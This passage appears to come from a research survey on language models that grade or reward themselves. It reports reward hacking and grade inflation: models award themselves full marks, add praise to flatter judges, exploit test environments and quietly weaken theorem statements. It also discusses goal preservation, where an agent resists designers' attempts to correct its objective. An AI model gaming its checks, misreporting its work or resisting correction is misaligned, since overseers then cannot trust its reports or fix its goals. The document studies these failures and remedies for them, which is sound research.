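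Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on maths problems without the true answers and tested on 500 others. It began at 61.5%. With ordinary voting, its score peaked at 79.2%, then fell to 47.5% by the end of training. With the slow copy, it finished at 79.7%, and the filter made almost no difference on this test. The slow copy therefore preserved the model's gains without anyone needing true answers to pick the best checkpoint, though on maths the model finished only about where ordinary voting had peaked. On a coding benchmark, it scored 27.1%, against 19.7% for the best checkpoint from ordinary voting.

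The slow copy has no independent source of information. If the original model favours a wrong answer, so does the copy, and over time it picks up whatever the current model learns. Longer training could therefore still end in collapse. Making the copy slower also has a drawback. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen copy of the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes, but moved the model much less in the direction that true labels would have.

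The two groups found opposite effects from increasing the number of votes. Bai and colleagues found that more votes delayed the collapse of ordinary voting. He and colleagues found that models using 32 votes collapsed within 180 steps and those using 16 within 220, while models using eight or fewer lasted through the whole dataset. The groups used different models, problems and sampling temperatures, any of which could explain the difference.

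### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

He and colleagues ended with a different kind of self-assessment. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 29, for example, 7 × 3 + 8 works. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The researchers had the model write an expression, then told the same model to check that the expression used each number once and reached the target, and used its judgment as the reward.

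This worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, as the model found expressions that its own checks wrongly passed. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct solutions rose throughout. A version already trained to follow instructions started above 60% and ended above 80%.

He et al. class this as an external reward, although the same network wrote and checked the answers. Unlike voting, the check includes a calculation whose result can contradict the answer. A model may be confident that its expression equals 29, then work through the sum and find that it equals 31. Self-assessment can therefore give a model new information if it makes the model do new work and the model does that work correctly. The version without instruction training managed this with only one of the two sets of checking instructions that the researchers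 tried.

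## Whether an agent that sets its own grade will inflate it, and what outside checks change

In the Countdown experiment, the model's verdicts were useful because it did the sums. A model that earns reward for a passing verdict can more easily skip the sums and pass everything. Long before anyone trained language models to grade themselves, theorists asked whether an agent would do this.

### The delusion box

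In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and an agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to change anything the agent observes, including its reward. They asked which kinds of agent would use it.

An agent that maximises reward would. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent believes with probability P that the box exists. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is then worth at least P per step. If the agent ignores the box, it earns an average of r̄ in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one. So it uses the box, at the latest, when

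P > P·r̄ + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.2 from honest work will use the box once it is 56% sure the box exists, while one that earns 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

Other aims fail in similar ways. An agent trying to reach a goal will make the box display the goal if that is quicker than reaching it. An agent that wants to predict correctly will make the box display something predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception. Because it wrote the box's program, it can learn nothing about the outside world from the output, so it has no lasting use for the box.

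An agent that uses the box still has a reason to act in the world if something outside could rewrite its code, since that would be the one remaining threat to its reward. Ring and Orseau argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments are not complete proofs. It proposes making an agent's utility depend on its model of the world instead of directly on its observations, so that faking an observation would not in itself count as success.

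### Full marks for everything

A language model that grades itself has a much simpler delusion box, which is the number it writes after its answer. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves that the best policy for such an agent is to give itself full marks. The proof assumes that honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1, that the inflated grade earns 1, the highest possible reward, and that the agent can inflate its grade in any situation.

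An agent that inflates at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no agent can earn more. If it works honestly for one step and inflates for ever after, it earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

With an honest reward of r = 0.2 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that always inflates its grade receives a total discounted reward of 10. One honest step at the start reduces this to 9.2, and always being honest reduces it to 2. The incentive to inflate is largest on tasks where honest work scores worst, which are often the tasks where people most want a reliable grade.

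Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three conditions. Inflation in the table is the average grade minus the average accuracy, and all figures are approximate.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Result on summarisation |
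|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score | Reward and accuracy both 0.20 |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score | Inflation of 0.55 |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade | Reward 0.95, accuracy 0.05, inflation 0.92 |

The last two conditions used the same instructions and differed only in whether the grade counted, so the extra inflation of 0.37 comes from rewarding the grade. Accuracy also fell, because training on the grade reinforces whatever summary happened to come before a high grade.

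The inflation of 0.55 is harder to interpret because some of it may come from how accuracy was measured. Africa and Ting call it overconfidence, but they used ROUGE, which counts how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score poorly. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, models whose grades did not count showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too low. When the grades counted, inflation on film reviews was about 0.20.

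An agent could inflate its grade and still do the task. Mistral graded itself higher than it deserved but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

These were small models trained for only 500 rounds, and they could cheat simply by writing a high number. Larger models might resist cheating, or inflate their grades in ways that are harder to spot. Africa and Ting also warn that removing the reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. It still has a reason to inflate its grades if people use them to decide whether to deploy it or which of its answers to train on.

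### Whether a learner would find the trick, or want it

The lemma describes the best policy, which a learner may never find. Training can only strengthen behaviour that an agent has tried. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, includes a grid with one tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with about 10¹⁶. An agent that never steps on the tile learns nothing about it. Ring and Orseau set this difficulty aside by assuming that their agent had already explored enough to believe the box existed.

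In the self-grading experiment, the model had to discover almost nothing to inflate its grades. A model that gives itself a range of grades will sometimes give a high one, and training then makes high grades more common.

An agent might also find a way to inflate its grade but have no reason to use it. If reward only strengthens the computations that came before it, as *Reward is not the optimization target* argues, a trained agent may care about something other than reward. The knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical example. But an agent can inflate its grades without wanting reward. Llama, for instance, may simply have acquired a habit of writing high numbers. The objection that an agent may not want reward is therefore strongest when cheating takes deliberate steps, like walking to a special tile, and weakest when ordinary variation in the agent's output is enough to start it.

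### A few true answers

Some ways of inflating a self-assigned grade take longer to find. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solve grade-school maths problems. The same model then read each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained with the true answers.

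When the researchers continued training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was right, such as calling it "the only logical conclusion", or repeated the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people to agree with whatever a survey asks them.

They next averaged the model's verdict with those of three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model found stock phrases that most of the graders accepted.

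An *outside check*, meaning evidence about success that the agent's own judgement cannot alter, worked better. The researchers showed the grader the true answer to some problems before asking whether the solution was correct. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

The logarithm may help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong solution from 0.90 to 0.99, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the grader is given the true answer, the probability of "Yes" might be only 0.0001, so the reward for a wrong solution is about 9 points lower than for a right one. One such problem in a hundred would then count for about as much as the other 99 combined.

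Rentschler and Roberts tested this with one model on easy problems, so 1% is not a general recommendation. The model solving the problems could not see which ones came with a true answer. Otherwise, it might have learned to be careful only on those.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that without information of this kind, no method can guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving correct answers. The same grader could accept only correct answers in one world and some wrong answers in another, yet training could produce the same record of answers and rewards in both. Nobody could tell from the record which world they were in. A correction based only on the record therefore can't be safe in every case, because a change that removes errors in one world may remove correct answers in the other. The same argument applies to averaging several graders, since the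 average is itself a grader.

Their analysis also suggests why accuracy can rise before it falls. Reward strengthens both correct answers and wrong answers that are accepted, and the larger the share of errors among accepted answers, the more strongly training tends to reinforce them. In a simple simulation, accuracy improved when errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, improved and then declined when they made up 30%, and declined throughout when they made up 50%.

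Moya and colleagues tried a remedy on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited accepted answers and used the results to push the model away from known errors, removing any part of that push that would have changed the overall acceptance rate. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

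That task had one obvious way to cheat, so the audits kept finding the same error. When errors are varied or rare, a small sample may miss most of them. The proof also assumes that audits are always right.

*TraPO* (2025) uses problems with known answers to keep self-generated rewards accurate. With labels on 10% of the data, it performs nearly as well as fully supervised training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the training method selects the problems most worth labelling.

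### Praise written for the judge

The same kind of flattery works on a separate judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what a computer environment will return, such as the output of a terminal command. Another language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. The model being trained learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

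The Qwen team responded in three ways. Some of the training data came with a short program that checked the prediction and gave it full marks or none, and the team combined the judge's scores with these results in a ratio of 9 to 1. The team also instructed the judge to mark any predictable part of the output by exact match, so praise there earned nothing. Software extracted the prediction and hid the model's reasoning, so the judge could not read the model's opinion of its own work.

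The 9-to-1 mix alone would be a weak deterrent. If the team averaged the two signals with those weights, a wrong prediction given the judge's top score would still earn 90% of the maximum. The exact matching probably matters more, because it leaves less to the judge's discretion.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that identified the keywords a judge favoured and began every explanation with a stock introduction full of them. The judge's verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Anyone who uses a model as a grader therefore needs to check it against human labels that were not used to tune it.

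### Proof checkers and running programs

Some graders are unaffected by praise or confident wording. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, rejects any proof with a missing step. Dafny, another programming language, checks whether a program meets a written specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes systems that use the results of such checks as rewards, not only to discard bad attempts.

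The weak point then becomes the statement that the agent has to prove. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, and someone has to notice if that requirement is missing.

An agent can exploit this by changing the statement. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes ordinary-language proofs for open mathematical problems. The paper reports that models sometimes added an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, and then presented the result as the original theorem. Such a proof could be valid without proving the original theorem. In formal systems, designers can prevent this by fixing the statement in advance so that the agent can't edit it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably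 Correct Code* (2026) adds hidden tests and an "integrity audit" that can overrule the program verifier.

The usual check for ordinary software is to run the program on test cases, which works only if the agent can't reach the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, runs that exploited their environment had a reported score of 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis tasks. The same system scored 68.1% in a clean environment with no tools.

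Test results can also train a model to judge code. *V1* (2026) trains one model to write programs and assess them, and rewards assessments that agree with the tests. The paper warns that the model may learn to write empty programs because they are easy to assess correctly. An agent rewarded for accurate self-assessment may therefore do worse work to make the assessment easier, unless good work earns a much larger reward.

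### Verifiers that check verifiers

Most mathematical proofs are in ordinary language, which Lean can't read. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to check such proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with small errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The model listed the problems in a proof and then gave it a score s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score.

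This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score but invent the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained a second model, the "meta-verifier", on those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it, so the figures may overstate the improvement.

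The model that wrote the proofs had the fault that Africa and Ting's lemma predicts. Asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the *accuracy* of its self-assessment. For a well-formatted answer, the reward was

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the mark for its written self-assessment. If m is 1 throughout, the rewards are:

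| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward is always higher for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and it is highest for a correct proof. Africa and Ting removed the incentive to inflate the grade by ignoring it. This reward also gives the model an incentive to grade itself accurately, but it needs a verifier whose score the model can't set.

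As the proofs improved, mathematicians took longer to label them, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier examined each new proof many times. Whenever it reported a problem, the team ran several meta-verifications and combined their results by vote to decide whether the problem was real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were upheld, the proof got that score. If no real problem turned up, it got full marks. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with those of experts.

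The procedure would also give full marks to a proof whose error neither model could detect, and later training would then teach the verifier to accept such errors. The best evidence that this did little damage comes from mathematicians outside the training loop, who graded the system's answers to recent competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

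*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) makes acceptance stricter by having its verifier read each proof eight times and accept it only if it judges the proof correct every time. Suppose one reading catches a subtle error 30% of the time. Eight independent readings would catch it 94% of the time, since 0.7⁸ is about 0.06. But if each reading also wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, the eight together reject about a third of them. Repeating the check also doesn't help with errors that the verifier always misses.

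### When nothing can test the result

Mathematics is a favorable test for all these methods, because a proof is either right or wrong and experts mostly agree which. Summaries, advice and research plans can't be checked that way. Designers can still check parts of them exactly, such as whether a quotation appears in the source. They can also compare answers with each other instead of grading each one separately. When a judge compares drafts in pairs, as in the story-writing method of Motwani and colleagues, one draft can win only if another loses. A model therefore can't raise all its grades at once, although it can still learn which kinds of draft the judge tends to pick.

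Another option is to reward a critic for objecting. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one model in two roles. As the solver, it answered a maths problem, and as the critic, it argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker, frozen model judged the exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

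Without a critic, the solver soon learned to earn reward from the judge for wrong answers, and accuracy fell as reward rose. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy high for much longer. Training with true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy high for longer matters more than the higher peak, since a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

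Moya and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns guarantees that hold whatever the truth is. Debate also assumes that a real flaw is easier to argue for than an invented one, which can be false. In early runs with no length limit, the critic won almost every exchange by writing more and more, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws.

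Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, do without a judge of quality altogether. Several models answer the same question, and a small "expert" model predicts one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The second model's score is

log P(answer 1 | answer 2) − log P(answer 1)

If seeing answer 2 raises the expert's probability for answer 1 from 0.2 to 0.6, answer 2 scores log 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that an honest, informative answer reflects facts about the world, and so helps predict other informed models' answers.

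Qiu and colleagues show that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no model can gain by being the only one to lie, and no other stable arrangement gives a higher average score. If starting beliefs differ, a similar result holds approximately for large and varied groups. They also found that retraining with these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost through malicious fine-tuning, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

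The method rewards models for reporting what they believe, which may be false. If all the models learned the same myth from the same websites, each would help predict the others' answers by repeating it. Majority voting has the same weakness, although here several models must share the mistake, not just one.

People can check a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that say which of two answers is better and explain why. With only two options, a model can often pick the right one for a bad reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 26% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34% of the time.

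The researchers then tried to detect bad reasons automatically, using 49 examples they had labelled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged the explanations directly, and 92% of the time when it compared their main points with a critique written by a person. The sample is small, but it suggests that models are still much better at checking explanations against a human critique than at judging them alone. Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues collected them for part of the data and trained another model to predict how the remaining explanations would have scored. They kept updating that model on fresh comparisons with the human critiques as the judge changed, and this worked about as well as having a human critique for every example.

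## Whether an agent can judge its final objective

A proof checker or a human critique can show that an agent's work falls short of a standard, but not that the standard itself is bad. An agent that chose its own goals, as Sutton would like, would also need a way to tell good goals from bad ones. A short argument suggests that it can't do this alone.

### The regress argument

1. To judge an objective, an agent needs a standard.
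2. That standard is the objective itself, another standard that the agent holds, or something outside the agent.
3. An agent that judges an objective by that same objective will approve of it.
4. If the agent uses another standard that it holds, the same question comes up about that standard.
5. If it uses something outside itself, the judgement is not purely its own.

So the agent learns nothing, postpones the question or relies on someone else. Ancient Greek sceptics used a similar argument against claims to knowledge, and the replies are similar too.

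An agent that changed its objective at random would not be judging it. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent with no motivations would have no motivation to learn better ones. An agent therefore has to start with some values, and these can bias what it learns next, especially if it is still learning its values while it works.

### Why an agent would keep the objective it has

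The third step has the most theory behind it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a malicious arsonist who suggests to a book-loving agent that it should love burning books instead. The agent refuses because its future self would then burn books, which is terrible by its present standard. Agents would resist even a small change. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would object to a new goal that included checkers, because it would then play less chess.

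Philosophers call this *goal preservation*. It is an example of instrumental convergence, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes as the idea that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Everitt and colleagues, shows that the argument depends on how an agent evaluates its future. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. They compare three kinds of agent:

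- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function, but doesn't realise that a change would affect how it behaves.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how its future self will behave.

Suppose the agent plays one game per step, gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and discounts the future at γ = 0.9. It now wins half its games. If it switched to a constant score of x per step, it would have no reason to try and would win only 5%. The constant score would be worth a discounted total of x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x.

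| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for the hedonistic agent to switch to a utility function that always returns 1, whatever its original function was. This agent does evaluate its objective, but it always prefers the one that is easiest to satisfy. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its utility function, so it might do so by accident. The realistic agent keeps its utility function, and the paper proves that any changes it makes to itself leave its behaviour just as good by its original standard. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* covered only agents that modify themselves when they expect a strict improvement.

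Because the realistic agent keeps its utility function stable, it will resist its designers' attempts to fix that function if they wrote the wrong one. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned about people's values, the agent would rather turn itself into one that doesn't learn. (An agent in an assistance game avoids this problem because its aim stays fixed while its beliefs about what people want change.) The proof also doesn't rule out a realistic chess agent tampering with the board.

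### When an agent would change its objective anyway

Goal preservation has exceptions. Omohundro gives the odd case of an agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible, which it can best achieve by overwriting the function. In a conflict, an agent might also add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show its enemies the result, because an opponent who knows it will retaliate is less likely to attack. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might accept a partial change of goals to avoid destruction.

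An agent can therefore have good reason to replace its objective, so the third step of the argument isn't always true. But in these cases the agent uses the old objective to decide whether the change is worthwhile, and doesn't discover that it was wrong to have that objective.

An agent can also lose its objective without deciding to. The proof about realistic agents assumes perfect reasoning, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine what happens without it. Suppose an agent's choices can fall short of the best available by up to ε, measured in today's discounted value. A loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) as much today, so a small error today can allow a much larger loss later:

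loss at step t ≤ min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is about 1.7 at step 50. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have earned from then on. By contrast, an agent that reasons perfectly but has a utility function with errors of at most 0.01 can never lose more than 0.2. The possible loss from mistaken beliefs about the world doesn't grow with time either.

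These are worst cases, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any time and that nobody corrects it. Still, their work shows that a proof about perfect agents gives little assurance about nearly perfect ones.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational. In a simplified version of one of their examples, taken from an online discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. They argue that she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it.

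The critic who tells this version replies that Marian goes wrong on the first day. She still wants a blue wall then, and keeping the goal is a necessary means of getting one. Another commenter puts the disagreement into symbols. Let V_t(s_t) be how good the state at time t is according to the agent's values at time t. An agent could maximise either of these:

V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

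An agent that maximises the first sum protects its present values, like the realistic chess player, while one that maximises the second, like the hedonistic player, would like to switch to values that are easy to satisfy. One of the paper's authors answers that they don't predict that an AI will change its goals, and accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. They claim only that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

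The critic seems right about any agent that plans using its present values, which is what most people mean by having a goal. But agents don't have to plan this way, as the paper points out. Whether a particular AI would protect its goals depends on how training shaped its planning.

### Wanting to want something else

The fourth step concerns an agent that judges its objective by another standard it holds. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people do this often, because they have desires about their own desires. *Frankfurt's Theory* describes his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to know what a craving feels like. She has a *second-order desire* because she wants to desire drugs, though she doesn't want to take any. An addict who wants his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him to act has a *second-order volition*, which is a desire to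 act on a particular desire.

Frankfurt called a creature without second-order volitions a *wanton*. A wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

The realistic chess agent's preference about its own utility function follows entirely from wanting to win at chess, so it doesn't show that the agent is more than a wanton. The addict's objection to the craving, by contrast, comes from somewhere other than the craving. To judge itself in Frankfurt's sense, an agent would have to represent its own motives, prefer some of them to others for reasons that don't come from the motive under review, and have enough control to act on that preference. For example, a summariser might notice that it is pursuing high scores and prefer to be moved by whether readers understand the post.

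The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and asked why it should have more authority than the first. The addict might also wish to be less disapproving of pleasure, and then question that wish. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can commit decisively to one desire, which ends the series. This describes how people stop asking, but doesn't show that they stopped in the right place. An AI faces a further problem if the same flawed reward shaped both its motive and its preference about that motive, because the two may share the same mistake.

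### Revising one value at a time

Watson's objection assumes that each standard rests on a higher one. The method of *reflective equilibrium*, which the philosopher John Rawls named, does not make that assumption. A person starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person gives up whichever seems less secure, and repeats the process until they all fit together. The person can give up any value this way, but always judges it by their other values.

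Suppose a summariser holds three commitments: to keep summaries under 48 tokens, to tell readers what the post says, and never to mislead anyone. It is given a post about a medicine whose warning won't fit within the limit. The second and third commitments both count against the first, so it relaxes the limit. In another case it might use the first and third to revise the second. It can make these revisions without a standard above all three.

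However, coherence doesn't determine which commitment an agent should give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes someone who has an end and believes that a certain means is necessary, but doesn't intend to take it. The person can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end or dropping the belief. Dropping the belief seems the least rational of the three, so an agent needs some idea of how firmly to hold each commitment.

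To judge its final objective, an agent also needs several commitments that are at least partly independent. An agent with a single utility function derives all its preferences from that function, so it has no other standard by which to judge it. The proofs about self-modification leave so little room for an agent to change its mind because they assume an agent of this kind.

A defender of the regress argument can reply that an agent's way of resolving conflicts is then its real final objective, and that the agent can't judge it. But the agent could revise this method a piece at a time too, using the rest of what it accepts. It can judge any one of its values this way, but it has no neutral position from which to judge all of them at once. This limit seems to be the part of the regress argument that is correct.

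A set of values can be coherent and still bad, like those of a consistent egoist or an agent that wants only paperclips. Two agents that start with different values may also reach different equilibria. An agent that only wants to avoid conflict can drop every commitment that causes it, which is not much better than choosing a utility function that always returns 1.

### Standards from outside

The fifth step is that a judgement based on an outside standard isn't purely the agent's own. "Outside" could mean that the standard came from elsewhere or that someone else still applies it. The first meaning would rule out people's judgements of their own aims too, since people learn most of their values from parents, friends and books, yet nobody concludes that they can't make moral judgements of their own. For designers, it matters more whether anyone can still correct the standard after the agent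 has adopted it.

An outside standard might also be a fact about what is worth pursuing, though philosophers have long disputed whether such facts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes that some philosophers take instrumental rationality, roughly the choice of suitable means to one's ends, to be the whole of practical rationality. On this view, an agent could become arbitrarily intelligent without finding its final aim irrational. If the view is wrong, the agent might discover that its aim is bad, but the discovery would change its behaviour only if it already cared about such discoveries.

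### What a trained agent's objective is

The agents discussed so far have had objectives that someone could write down. A trained neural network has a policy and a reward that shaped that policy, but no line of code that specifies its objective.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues against assuming that an agent wants its reward. He imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as noticing rubbish and grabbing it. Later the AI learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Doing so would make the AI more likely to press it again. But training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, not to think about buttons, so Turner sees no reason for it to press the button.

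He answers two obvious objections. The first is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours pursuing reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. The second objection is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. He replies that the proofs require conditions such as trying every action, which no agent could safely do in the real world.

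Turner also relies on goal preservation. An AI that cares about tidying up can predict that pressing the button would make it stop caring about that, so it would leave the button alone.

According to a 2023 note, the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world. Turner had not analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models. He expects agents to value reward to some extent, though not as their main motive. He also corrected an early claim that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it.

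Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected in the comments. He argued that a system that understands the world well can choose actions because it expects them to earn reward. This will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. He thought an agent would avoid this only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of human feedback, where an agent can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which action people will rate most highly.

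Decisions based on predicting the grader can become the majority even if their reward is only slightly higher. Suppose 1% of a model's decisions are of this kind and always earn 0.92, while the rest aim at the task and always earn 0.90. Under the idealised update that He and colleagues used to analyse majority voting, with β = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of the first kind by e^(0.02/0.1), or about 1.22. After 30 rounds, they make up about 80% of decisions. But if the model never thinks about the grader, their share stays at zero.

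Turner's argument is about which thoughts exist for reward to strengthen, while Christiano's is about which of those thoughts come to dominate. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it probably already has some thoughts about reward. The late o3 checkpoint, which kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, fits Christiano's prediction better. It doesn't contradict Turner's narrower claim, which excludes such models.

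Steven Byrnes took a position in between, saying that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. If reward and task completion coincide in the first few examples, the agent may come to want either or both. An agent that wants only to complete the task might later become capable enough to avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Regularisation, which penalises some solutions during training, can also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Richard Ngo agreed with much of the essay but thought that Turner stated his case too strongly and overestimated how many researchers had made the mistake.

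In reply to Christiano, Turner suggested that a policy in the early or middle stages of training is a collection of habits that different situations activate, without one clear objective behind them. If so, the agent has no single final objective to judge. It may have several motives that sometimes conflict, which reflective equilibrium requires. The result would depend on which motives training had produced and which of them prevailed.

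### Keeping a standard after the reward stops

A person praised for kindness as a child may stay kind when nobody is there to praise them. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) presents a simple model of how this could happen. An agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid containing obstacles and a green square. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. While a "caregiver" is present, the agent receives a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square.

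After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, but the agent keeps learning. An ordinary agent soon stops going to the square. If the square is four steps away, the net reward for the trip used to be 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, and now it is −0.18.

The researchers gave another agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver was there. Afterwards, the agent learned from those predictions:

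utility = cost of moving + P × (caregiver's reward) + (1 − P) × (predicted reward)

P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The agent could also learn new things without the caregiver. The researchers trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then gave them grids with five. Agents that kept learning from their internal reward did better than agents whose policies were frozen, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward carried over to new conditions better than the policy did. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square, but that player could get there only after the agent moved a boulder out of the way. The agent kept helping after the caregiver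 left.

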